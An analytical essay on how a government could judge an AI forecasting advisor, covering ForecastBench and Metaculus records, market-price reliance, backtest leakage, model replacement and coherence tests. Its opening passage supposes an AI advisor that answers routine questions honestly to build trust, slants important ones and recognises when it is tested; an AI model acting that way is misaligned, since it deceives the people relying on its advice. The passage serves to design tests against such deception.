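An advisor will pass tests without knowledge only if someone wants it to, but that could be the vendor rather than the advisor. A vendor could add the two-forecast method to any model with a few lines of code. The method needs prompt feedback and gets poor Brier scores, so it is unlikely to fool a buyer who uses a proper scoring rule and compares the scores with a baseline.

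Sobel's model assumes much more. The enemy has to keep the same aim over many questions, judge which ones are important and answer the rest honestly. Many AI systems start each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so they can't manage a reputation as a person would, but a fixed tendency to answer routine questions well and slant the important ones would produce the same record. That tendency could come from a flaw in training, or from the people who built or instructed the system, in which case the aims are theirs. Testers have found that AI models sometimes recognise when someone is testing them.

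Morris's assumptions apply less directly to AI systems. A current model may not care whether this leader consults it next year, but its developer does and can train it to avoid answers that make customers suspicious. The model's forecasts on politically sensitive questions might then be bland for commercial reasons, while its interest rate forecasts remained excellent.

With an AI advisor, unlike a human one, the leader can put the same question to fresh copies, telling some that it is a routine exercise and others that a 10 billion decision depends on the answer. If the answers differ systematically, she learns something about the system's motives that she could not have learned from 300 correct forecasts on small matters. Identical answers are weaker evidence, since a system that recognizes the test would give them too.

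## What AI forecasters' records show so far

In the two main public tests, the best AI systems now forecast events up to a few months away about as accurately as the best human forecasters. Almost none of the AI systems' forecasts for events many years away have been scored, because too little time has passed.

### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks, ForecastBench issues new questions about events whose outcomes are still unknown. Each round now has 500 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Half are dataset questions, which software generates by filling in templates with regularly updated data such as conflict records, share prices and economic statistics. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days to late December 2025 than in an average 30-day period over the previous year. For each dataset question, a system receives a recent figure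 and makes forecasts for up to eight horizons, from a week to ten years.

The other half are market questions, which the institute takes from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Examples are whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025, and whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. Each system gives one probability per question. In the main competition, it also receives the market price from about ten days earlier, or the website's combined forecast if the site has no trading.

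The institute scores the two halves separately with the difficulty-adjusted Brier score and averages the results. It adds a new system to the main leaderboard 50 days after the system's first forecasts, because its analysis suggested that a reliable estimate takes about that long. A preliminary leaderboard covers only dataset questions and usually lists a system after about ten days.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared its first 17 language models with superforecasters, who beat the best model by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. The models did only about as well as the median answer from a survey of the general public. By October 2025, the public's median had fallen from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd. The best model at that point, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower scores are better).

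### The claim of parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi, had a p-value of 0.41. This means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, 41% of the time. Two xAI systems had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and Google DeepMind's system had a p-value of 0.14.

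These results are compatible with equal skill but do not establish it, because a test with too few questions would also miss a real gap. Half of the superforecasters' score comes from only 57 resolved market questions, by Dominus's count, and the other half from 521 dataset questions. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters. Dominus estimates that the system's Brier score was 0.022 lower than the market's, and that the superforecasters' score was 0.017 lower. But the 95% confidence interval around each figure is about 0.034 wide, roughly seven times the gap between them, so the order could easily be luck.

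The institute itself cautioned that the overlapping intervals are more consistent with parity than with AI superiority, and that rankings may shift as more questions resolve.

With several hundred entries, the top one will also usually owe its place partly to luck. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, but Good Judgment pointed out that only one still did by April. By July, however, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard, which is harder to explain by luck, even though the top three came from one company and probably share strengths and weaknesses.

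Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price they had been shown. None beat it convincingly after a correction for running so many tests. Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) did, but about two such results would be expected by luck alone. Dominus still considers them worth reporting because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. For Cassi, that is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the institute had singled it out for its position on the same leaderboard.

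### Newer human opponents

About a week after the announcement, Good Judgment made a more basic objection in *Not So Fast*. The company sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and in a large randomised trial, teams did better than individuals.

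GPT-4.5 answered none of the superforecasters' questions, so the institute had to compare GPT-4.5 with the superforecasters through other models that shared some questions with each. The institute acknowledges that such comparisons grow less reliable every month. It planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

Metaculus's tournaments for AI forecasters avoid the problem because its professional forecasters ("Pros") answer the same questions as the bots during the same season. In spring 2026, ten Pros answered 99 of the 297 questions. Metaculus compared their combined forecast on each question with that of the ten best bots, which it had chosen by their results on the other questions. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability for the actual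 outcome to the Pros' probability. If the Pros gave the actual outcome 80%, a score of −20 means the bot team gave it about 65%, and a score of −1 means about 79%.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

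The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on 1 December. If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The spring result had a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots could have been anywhere from clearly worse to slightly better.

In July, Good Judgment could still cite these tournaments as evidence that Pros led by a large margin, but the two 2026 results rule out that argument. The old baseline is a good reason to distrust the exact ForecastBench ranking, but the claim that the best systems are close to the best people held up in a test against new human opponents.

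A government that buys one system will get somewhat less accuracy than the bot team achieved. The top bot alone scored −4.51 in spring. Nine of the ten individual Pros ranked above every bot that season, but only four did in summer. Adding more systems does not solve the problem, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

AI systems have also done well in an open contest, the Metaculus Cup. An AI system won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such successes to exhibition results and does not treat them as strict head-to-head tests.

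### What the market price contributes

In 2025 GPT-4.5 led ForecastBench's models on market questions largely by repeating the price it had been shown. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and 26 of 122 matched them exactly. Cassi's system used market prices more deliberately. When its forecast differed a lot from the price, a language model reviewed the disagreement and could adjust the forecast. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half the gap at the time between the best AI systems and superforecasters.

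Consulting a price is sensible, and the superforecasters saw the prices too. But a leader who can look up the price herself needs to know what the advisor adds to it. Dominus worked this out on the Brier Index, where higher is better:

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Anyone who always answers 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
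| Anyone who repeats the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The price accounted for nearly all of the skill of ForecastBench's own models, and they would have done better by repeating it unchanged.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by Vaticinus Research, a group that develops forecasting systems, reaches a similar result with a different method. It predicts each outcome from the market price alone, then adds the AI forecast and measures how much the logarithmic score improves. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds and 370,972 forecasts, the improvement was about 0.001, and it did not grow between 2024 and 2026. This raises the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1% of its value. For the superforecasters, the improvement was about 0.09, which raises that probability by roughly 9% of its value.

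The human figure comes from a few dozen questions in a single round, so the ratio between the two could change a lot. The preprint also covers mostly standard models that ForecastBench runs itself. Specialised systems with search and other tools did somewhat better, though Vaticinus Research calls this evidence fragile.

Betting profits suggest that some systems can identify questions the market has mispriced. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, bets on questions where its system disagrees with the price, and had made 6% since June on $100,000, the Hindustan Times reported. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. But bettors can skip questions where they have no advantage, and people who lost money with similar systems have little reason to tell a newspaper.

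According to Good Judgment's summary, the Financial Times tested an AI system on past interest-rate decisions by the US central bank and found that it matched the market's accuracy. The system relied heavily on market-based measures, according to its own explanations.

The chip strategy has no market price to draw on, because nobody trades on whether a particular plant will reach its target yield. The leader therefore needs a record on one-off events that have no market. The index of 51.5 is too pessimistic, because those models had no tools and could not look anything up. AI systems do very well on dataset questions, which also have no market forecast, but many of those questions reward looking up figures and working out base rates. The Metaculus results are probably the closest match. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots, although a bot with a search tool may have found prices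 for similar questions elsewhere.

### How far ahead the scored questions look

Karger, Chen and colleagues designed ForecastBench to cover long horizons. Its dataset questions have horizons of 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, and one, three, five and ten years. But the first forecasts date from July 2024, so the one-year answers began to come due in July 2025. The first three-year answers come due in July 2027, and the first ten-year answers in July 2034. Nobody has yet scored an AI system's forecast on these questions at a horizon longer than a year.

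A market question could in principle have taken almost two and a half years to resolve. While a question was still open, the original design scored a forecast by its distance from the latest market price. A system could therefore earn a good score for years on a question such as the Mars landing by staying close to the market price.

Other records are shorter still. The questions in Metaculus's spring tournament opened from January 2026 and resolved by May. Typical ones were about Tesla's first-quarter deliveries and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, runs a yearly contest with Metaculus that AI systems may enter. Its *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* asks for questions whose answers will be known by the end of 2027.

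Even so, companies already provide much longer-range forecasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asks FutureSearch's system whether respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7% and explained that vaccines or air cleaning would have to work, reach the market in time and be widely adopted. The explanation is quite persuasive, but the main reason to take the number seriously is the system's success on questions about next month, and nobody knows whether it is any good at questions about 2040.

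The techniques that produce short-range success may also matter less over ten years. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from official Ethiopian documents, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. Such research would take a person far longer, and it helps when someone has already published the deciding fact, but no document available in 2027 can show the 2036 chip supply. Metaculus's instructions to its own bots include the line "the world changes slowly most of the time", which is good advice for short-range questions. Over a decade, following it could make a system overlook the structural breaks on which a strategy depends.

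Published breakdowns of AI accuracy by horizon are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute's reports of October 2025 and July 2026 separate scores by type of question but not by horizon. ForecastBench's data should make such a breakdown possible, because the systems answer the same question at several horizons, from a week to a year. The comparison would need a baseline at each horizon, since distant events are harder for everyone to forecast. Suppose a system scores 0.10 at one month and 0.20 at one year, where lower is better, while a forecast of no change scores 0.15 and 0.22. The system's advantage over that baseline shrinks from 33% to 9%, and a government should hesitate to assume that it still has much advantage at ten years.

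The results due in July 2027 should also show whether the models that did best at one month did best at three years, because the same models answered at short and long horizons. That would give a first estimate of the correlation for which the leader had to assume a value anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6. Researchers would need to interpret the estimate carefully, because all the models faced the same three years of world events and their wide range of ability would inflate the correlation.

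Strategic advice also depends on conditional forecasts, such as whether the plants will reach their yield target if parliament approves the full subsidy. The record on these is thin at any horizon. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. Even a leader interested only in 2029 should therefore give less weight to a record built on ordinary questions.

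### Testing on the past

Backtesting seems to avoid the wait. The tester asks an AI system about past events, after removing everything the system could have learned since a chosen date. The tester can then check the answers at once and repeat the exercise as often as needed. Companies that build AI forecasters routinely do this to find out which instructions and data improve accuracy.

The AIA Forecaster, a well-known example, searches for news repeatedly, makes several forecasts and has a supervising model reconcile them. Alur and colleagues (2025) tested it on two earlier ForecastBench rounds whose outcomes they could already look up. It scored 0.108, slightly better than the superforecasters' median of 0.111. Alur and colleagues checked the search results for information from after the forecast date and found it in 1.65% of them. If leaked facts had let the system answer just 3% of the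 questions perfectly, its average score would have improved by about 0.003, its entire lead over the superforecasters. A forecast can draw on many search results, so the share of affected questions may well exceed 1.65%.

Alur and colleagues also ran a live test on 64 markets in August 2025, where leakage was impossible. The system's Brier score was about 0.10, and they said that 64 questions were too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's. Without search, its Brier score in live testing was 3.6 times as high, so its accuracy evidently depended heavily on recent news.

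Leakage through search is hard to stop because web pages change. An article from March may include a correction from June, and an old page may display today's headlines beside the text. A search engine's date filter can miss both.

The other main way a model can learn outcomes is through its training data. Developers may state the month in which that data ends, but Karger, Chen and colleagues note that such dates are often estimates, and that later stages of training can add newer facts. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found a 52% gap in Brier scores between models told to ignore the outcome and models that did not know it.

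The choice of questions can also leak information. A tester who writes questions in 2026 about 2020 is likely to ask about things that turned out to matter. A question about whether a particular small bank will fail is a strong hint that it did, since the tester probably wouldn't have thought to ask otherwise.

To test ten-year forecasts in this way, researchers would need a model trained only on text at least ten years old. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford have gone much further back, training a model called talkie on text published before 1931. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's output described a 2026 of steamships and railways and called a second world war unlikely, although it also included warnings of dangerous tensions in Europe and between China and Japan.

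Later facts got into even talkie's training data. Books from the 1920s came with prefaces from later editions, libraries had recorded some dates wrongly, and despite a filter the model picked up information about Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations. Much of the text from the period is also badly scanned, and the shortage of clean text makes talkie far weaker than a current advisor. If it forecasts badly ten years ahead, we can't tell whether a stronger model would do better.

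A model trained only on data up to 2016 would have more text to learn from, and its forecasts for 2026 could be scored immediately. This would be a good experiment, but it would cover only one decade, in which a pandemic and a few large wars affected many questions at once. The developer would also have to train the model from scratch, and the track record would be for a model that no government would be using.

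### Routine accuracy and extreme events

Weather forecasting offers a cleaner test of how an AI system performs in conditions outside the range of its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained several versions of an AI weather model called FourCastNet on global weather data from 1979 to 2015. They gave one version all the data and removed every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above from the data for another. They tested both on Category 5 storms, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023.

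The two versions were about equally accurate on global weather overall, but the one trained without strong storms could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately. Comparing their overall accuracy would not have revealed this difference before the first severe hurricane.

Some versions had strong storms removed from their training data for only one ocean region, such as the North Atlantic. These versions showed some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. The model was therefore worse at extrapolating from weak storms to strong ones than at applying what it had learned in one region to another. Eurasia Review's *Before The Frost* mentions a 2026 study in *Science Advances* that found a related weakness in five AI weather models, which made larger errors than physics-based models when the weather broke records.

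A language model is very different from a weather model like FourCastNet, so the comparison is limited. It has read about blockades, trade wars and collapsed industries in many countries, and may be able to apply those cases to a new one, as FourCastNet applied what it learned from one ocean to another. An event with no close precedent anywhere would be harder to forecast, and the leader couldn't detect a weakness there from a record of several hundred forecasts about interest rates and bills in parliament.

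According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One example it lists is a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year. Forecasters usually start with a historical base rate and adjust it slightly, which may work badly in a field that is changing faster than before. Some experts disagree and regard the misses as one large error counted many times, since different AI capabilities tend to advance together. Three or four years of correlated misses can't settle the disagreement, but the same problem could affect advice on chip strategy, which also depends on a fast-changing technology.

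### Whose record it is

New AI models replace old ones much faster than strategies mature. The research organisation Epoch AI calculated in 2026 that the median model stays at the top of its index of AI capabilities for about seven weeks. ForecastBench waits 50 days before adding a model to its main leaderboard, so by the time a leading model appears there, a stronger one has typically overtaken it. Ten years contains about 75 such periods.

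The first ten-year results from ForecastBench, due in 2034, will be about models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, which will probably have been replaced by then. Human forecasters also change in ten years, but the person who made a forecast is often still available to explain it and make the next one.

A government could keep using the model whose record it trusts, if the developer agrees to keep running it. Results from Daily Oracle, a test of questions drawn from daily news, suggest that the model's forecasts would become less accurate. As models' training data aged over four years, their accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by about a fifth. Access to recent news reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

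If the government moves to the newer version instead, some of the old record probably still applies. The developer may have used much of the same data and many of the same methods, and newer models have generally been better forecasters. On ForecastBench, the best score improved by about 0.016 a year. But a particular replacement may not follow that trend. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran 65 models or settings of models with essentially the same instructions. GPT-5.1 came first with an average score of 11.3, while its successor, GPT-5.2, scored 8.6 at the same setting, barely above the older o3 at 8.5. The intervals for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 overlap widely, so the newer model may not be worse, but after almost 300 questions there was still no evidence that the upgrade had helped.

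The model is also only one part of a forecasting system. Cassi has kept the overall design of its forecaster while changing how it gathers information, and it can swap the models inside. Until spring 2026, at least one of Metaculus's own simple bots had finished in the top ten of every tournament, but that season more elaborate systems displaced them all. A company's record can therefore reflect its methods as much as its model, and the part due to its methods is more likely to last when the model changes.

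Other things the leader has learned about the old version are less likely to hold for the new one. If she had found that events the old version called 99% likely happened only 85% of the time, she would have to measure that again for the new version. The old version's honest answers are also weak evidence about the new version's motives, because a new round of training can introduce a slant.

Running both versions on the same questions for a while before retiring the old one is a sensible precaution, but a government that collects 300 results a year would have only about 40 after seven weeks. Under the assumptions used earlier for sample size, with 40 questions it could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.066 or more in Brier score. Forty questions are therefore enough to catch a serious fault in the new version, but far too few to show that it is as good as the old one. To build a useful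 record before the next replacement, a government has to ask hundreds of questions at once, most of them resolving within weeks, which skews the record even further towards the shortest horizons.

When the yield result arrives in 2029, the leader will compare it with a probability from a system that probably nobody uses any more. The result will still matter for the chip plan, because good yields are linked to a secure supply whichever system pointed that out. But she will learn very little from it about the advisor she is using by then. She would learn more by giving that advisor the original plan and asking what it would have forecast, though it may already know the result.

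## Tests that do not wait for the outcome

Some faults in a forecast for 2036 can be found long before 2036. If an advisor gives a 51% chance that the chip supply will be secure and, in a separate conversation, a 60% chance that it won't be, at least one of the numbers is wrong. The leader can check for this in an afternoon. She can also track how the 51% changes over the years and compare it with other forecasters' estimates. None of these tests requires knowing the outcome, so she can use them on forecasts at any horizon, with whichever version of the advisor she has at the time.

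### Coherence between questions

A forecaster's probabilities are coherent if together they obey the laws of probability. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested language models with ten coherence checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. The table applies them to the chip plan. "Yield" means the lead plant meets its target by the end of 2029, and "secure" means the country's chip supply is secure at the end of 2036.

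| Check | Rule | Chip-plant example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | Secure 51%, not secure 49% |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words gets the same answer | 51% however an official phrases it |
| Consequence | An event is no likelier than anything it guarantees | Permits by 2027: 80%; permits by 2028: at least 80% |
| And | Both events together are no likelier than the less likely one, and at least as likely as the sum minus 100% | Yield and secure: between 11% and 51% |
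| Or | At least one of two events is at least as likely as the likelier one, and no likelier than their sum | Yield or secure: at least 60% |
| And-or | The two chances add up to the chance of both plus the chance of at least one | 60% + 51% = 39% + 72% |
| But | The chance of at least one is the chance of the first plus the chance of the second without the first | 72% = 60% + 12% |
| Conditional | The chance of one event, times the chance of another given the first, is the chance of both | 60% × 65% = 39% |
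| Chained conditional | The same rule for three events | Permits 80% × yield given permits 63% × secure given both 65% = 33% |
| Expected evidence | The overall chance is the average over the branches, weighted by how likely each branch is | 60% × 65% + 40% × 30% = 51% |

Paleka and colleagues asked the model each question separately. A model that sees related questions together can adjust its answers to make them consistent.

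No forecaster's answers are perfectly consistent, since the same model may give 48% on one run and 50% on the next. Paleka and colleagues therefore measure how large an inconsistency is. They treat the probabilities as prices and calculate how much a trader could be certain to win. For each question, the trader replaces the model's probability with her own. Her profit is the natural logarithm of the ratio of her probability for the actual outcome to the model's probability for it.

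Suppose the advisor gives 50% to a secure supply and 60% to an insecure one. The trader's best choice is to restate these as 44.9% and 55.1%. If the supply turns out secure, she loses 0.106 on the first question, because she lowered its probability from 50% to 44.9%. She gains 0.117 on the second, where the probability left for a secure supply has risen from 40% to 44.9%. That makes a profit of about 0.01, and she makes the same profit if the supply is not secure. For stated probabilities a and b of an event and its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

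−2 ln(√(a(1−b)) + √((1−a)b)).

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is 0.01 or more. The measure penalizes the same gap more heavily when the probabilities are near 0% or 100%. If an advisor gives 89% to an event and 1% to its opposite, the total is ten points short of 100% and the profit is 0.057, almost six times the threshold. This strictness suits a government worried about rare disasters such as blockades.

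The models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them all. Even o1-mini, which OpenAI built for step-by-step reasoning, failed the negation check on 58% of questions from forecasting websites.

Coherence could stand in for a long-range record if coherent forecasters were also accurate. Paleka and colleagues compared each model's trading losses with the Brier score it received once the questions had resolved. In the next table, a positive correlation means the less coherent models also tended to be less accurate.

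| Check | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The 0.92 correlation is probably an overestimate, because it is the highest of forty from a small group of models. On the news questions, the models that did better on negation were, if anything, less accurate. Strong models also tend to be good at everything. Error rates on a general knowledge exam, which does not test coherence, correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38.

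All these questions had resolved by late August 2024, within months of the forecasts, so even a perfect correlation would have linked coherence only to short-range accuracy. Paleka and colleagues hypothesise that the link extends to longer horizons, and they published 3,000 checks built from questions that resolve by 2028. Researchers can already use those checks to measure coherence, but cannot compare it with accuracy until the questions resolve.

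Choosing a forecaster whose answers are already coherent is also different from correcting a forecaster's answers to make them coherent. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks a model several related questions and replaces its answers with the trader's corrected ones, much as 50% and 60% became 44.9% and 55.1%. The system did better on the checks it was correcting for, but not reliably on other checks. Such a correction can make two probabilities consistent without adding any knowledge of chips, and the system's forecasts did not become reliably more accurate.

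An advisor can even do well on these checks without giving any information. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. By the rules in the first table, it passes seven of the ten checks and fails only the "but" check and the two conditional ones. That may help explain why the conditional checks tracked accuracy best.

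### Coherence in newer models

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, OpenForecaster, to forecast and then ran it on the 2028 checks. They trained it on about 52,000 questions that other models had written from news articles, rewarding it for correct answers and well-judged confidence. OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025.

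Its effect on coherence is less clear, partly because Chandak and colleagues give two sets of figures. Their main text reports improvements of 44% on the trading measure and 19% on a second, statistical measure. Their check-by-check results show improvements of just 15% and 4%, and only these match the scores they list. On the trading measure, violations fell by 75% for the "and" check, 15% for the conditional check and 3% for the chained check, but rose by 46% for the negation check.

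Training made the model a considerably better short-range forecaster but hardly changed its score on one of the two checks that had tracked accuracy best. OpenForecaster's average violation was still 0.026, more than twice the violation produced by a mismatch between 50% and 60%.

Ten separate checks can also miss contradictions that appear only when many answers are combined. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) look for all such contradictions at once. A Dutch book is a set of bets, at the forecaster's stated probabilities, that makes money whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book against it exists. Andrews and Sarkar use a computer to search for the bets with the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked.

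In one example, a model gave 40.00% to a share's return falling in one range, 38.33% to the range next to it, and 81.67% to the two ranges combined. The separate answers add up to only 78.33%. A trader who buys the two separate bets and sells the combined one, a third of a unit each, is certain to make 0.011 units. This profit is also the size of the smallest correction that would make the answers coherent, measured by the largest change to any one probability. Here, each of the three probabilities has to change by 1.1 percentage points.

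Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 14 events about a share's return the next day. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent, with an average profit of 0.002, which means its answers needed a correction of about a fifth of a percentage point. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average profit of 0.199, or a correction of about 20 points. The Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but they ranked the models in largely the same order as coherence did, with a correlation of 0.91.

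Andrews and Sarkar could also distinguish 101 of the 105 possible pairs of models by coherence, but only 32 by Brier score. That is attractive for a government that would otherwise need hundreds of resolved questions to compare two advisors. But a hundredfold difference in coherence went with a difference of 0.019 in Brier score, so a clear win on coherence may mean very little difference in accuracy. All the forecasts were about share returns, and some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would affect their Brier scores.

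They also asked GPT-OSS-120B about a share's return on a single day two, five or ten years later, and found average profits of 0.008, 0.007 and 0.008. These are higher than the 0.002 for the next day, though the wording of the questions changed too. It is mildly reassuring that the answers did not become less coherent between two years and ten, but one day's return in 2035 is a much simpler subject than a country's chip supply.

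How an official asks a question can matter more than the forecast's horizon. When Andrews and Sarkar added a note from the user, such as a gut feeling that the probability was about 70%, incoherence could rise about tenfold. Even a remark about having had coffee increased it. So did a relevant headline about the company, which suggests that background papers from the leader's staff might do the same. When one question listed all 14 events, the model's incoherence almost disappeared. A vendor could therefore make an advisor look very coherent by having it consider a whole family of questions before answering any. This might also improve the advisor's judgment, but the coherence alone would not show that.

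### How a forecast should change over time

Coherence also applies to forecasts made on different dates. An advisor that gives a 51% forecast today but expects to give 60% on average next year has a reason to give 60% now. Today's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts the advisor might give later, weighted by how likely each one is. Mathematicians call this the martingale property.

The chip figures have this property. The yield news has a 60% chance of raising the forecast to 65% and a 40% chance of lowering it to 30%, which averages to 51%. The leader therefore cannot improve on the 51% by guessing where the forecast will go next.

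She can often guess the direction, though. In this example a rise is more likely than a fall, but a fall would be larger, so the two balance out. Lewis, in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, uses this point to defend forecasters whose probabilities drift steadily one way, arguing that only the average of the possible future forecasts has to equal the present one. Critics treat such a drift as a sign of sluggishness because they think a rational forecaster would have moved to the final probability at once.

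Questions with deadlines show this most clearly. If the risk of a blockade is 1% a year, the chance of one within ten years is 9.6%. After a year without a blockade, nine years remain and the chance is 8.6%. Each year, the forecast is 99% likely to fall by about a point and 1% likely to jump to 100%. An advisor that lowered its forecast at once to avoid the drift would understate the risk.

Lewis shows that the same thing happens without a deadline. A forecaster who gives a presidential candidate a 60% chance expects most of the coming news to favour that candidate. Good news might raise the forecast to 63% and bad news might lower it to 54%, which averages 60% if good news is twice as likely as bad. A leader who sees her advisor go from 51% to 53%, 56% and 60% can't conclude from that alone that it reacts too slowly. To find out, she would have to check its calibration over many questions.

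Direction is therefore a poor test, but total movement can be a better one. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that a forecaster who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be getting closer to certainty. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability. They measure uncertainty at probability p as p(1−p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, over any period and with any kind of news.

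The proof takes two lines. If the forecast goes from p to q, movement minus reduction is

(q−p)² − [p(1−p) − q(1−q)] = (2p−1)(p−q).

The martingale property means that q equals p on average, so the right-hand side is zero on average. It is positive whenever a forecast moves back towards 50%, so an advisor that repeatedly becomes confident and then retreats will show too much movement.

Suppose the advisor's forecast for 2036 goes from 50% to 80%, then to 40%, then to 90%.

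| Change | Movement | Uncertainty before | Uncertainty after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 80% to 40% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.24 | −0.08 |
| 40% to 90% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Total | 0.50 | | | 0.16 |

The movement is about three times the reduction, which suggests overreaction but doesn't prove it, because the two are equal only on average for a rational advisor. Events may have justified the large swings. Perhaps the plants started very well, the rival then cut off minerals, and an ally finally offered a permanent supply. For a path that starts at 50% and ends in certainty, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster's total movement exceeds about 2.07 at most 5% of the time. This path's total would be only 0.51 if it ended at 100% and 1.31 if it ended at 0%. Both totals are below the proven limit, though Augenblick and Rabin's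 numerical work suggests that the true limit is also about 1.31.

A single path with too little movement is even weaker evidence. If someone has to go a year without a blunder, each day without one makes success a little more likely, so a rational forecast can rise gradually to certainty with very little total movement.

The leader can get a more useful answer by testing many forecasts together. She doesn't have to wait for the questions to resolve, because the equality also holds for each revision. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main test only when the total movement is at least 3. A typical revision of five percentage points contributes 0.0025, so she would need about 1,200 revisions, or a hundred long-range questions revised monthly for a year. The advisor has to stay the same throughout, because a change caused by a new model version is not a response to news.

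An advisor that ignores news can pass this test. If it forecasts 51% every month, whatever happens, its forecasts show no movement and no reduction in uncertainty, which satisfies the equality exactly. To detect the problem, the leader has to compare the forecasts with what the advisor said beforehand about the effect of a good yield.

### How forecasters revise in practice

Human forecasters tend to revise their forecasts too much. Augenblick and Rabin studied more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than reduction in uncertainty. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question usually moved a lot on others, so excess movement seems to be a stable trait. In a large sports betting market, movement and uncertainty reduction were almost equal once the researchers removed very rapid price changes.

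In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from the same series of tournaments. The most accurate forecasters revised often and in small steps. Less skilled forecasters tended to re-enter their first answer or to make rare, large revisions. Those who revised in small steps did better because their first forecasts needed less correction. Frequent updaters looked up more information and improved over time. By this standard, the path from 50% to 90% in the table would be a bad sign, because its average revision is 40 points.

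Much of this may not apply to an AI advisor. For a person, revising a forecast every few days takes effort, so frequent revision is a sign of diligence. A language model can do it automatically with almost no human effort, and a vendor can make the revisions small by averaging each new answer with the last few. Most of the tournament questions also resolved within a year, so even for people the finding concerns short-range skill.

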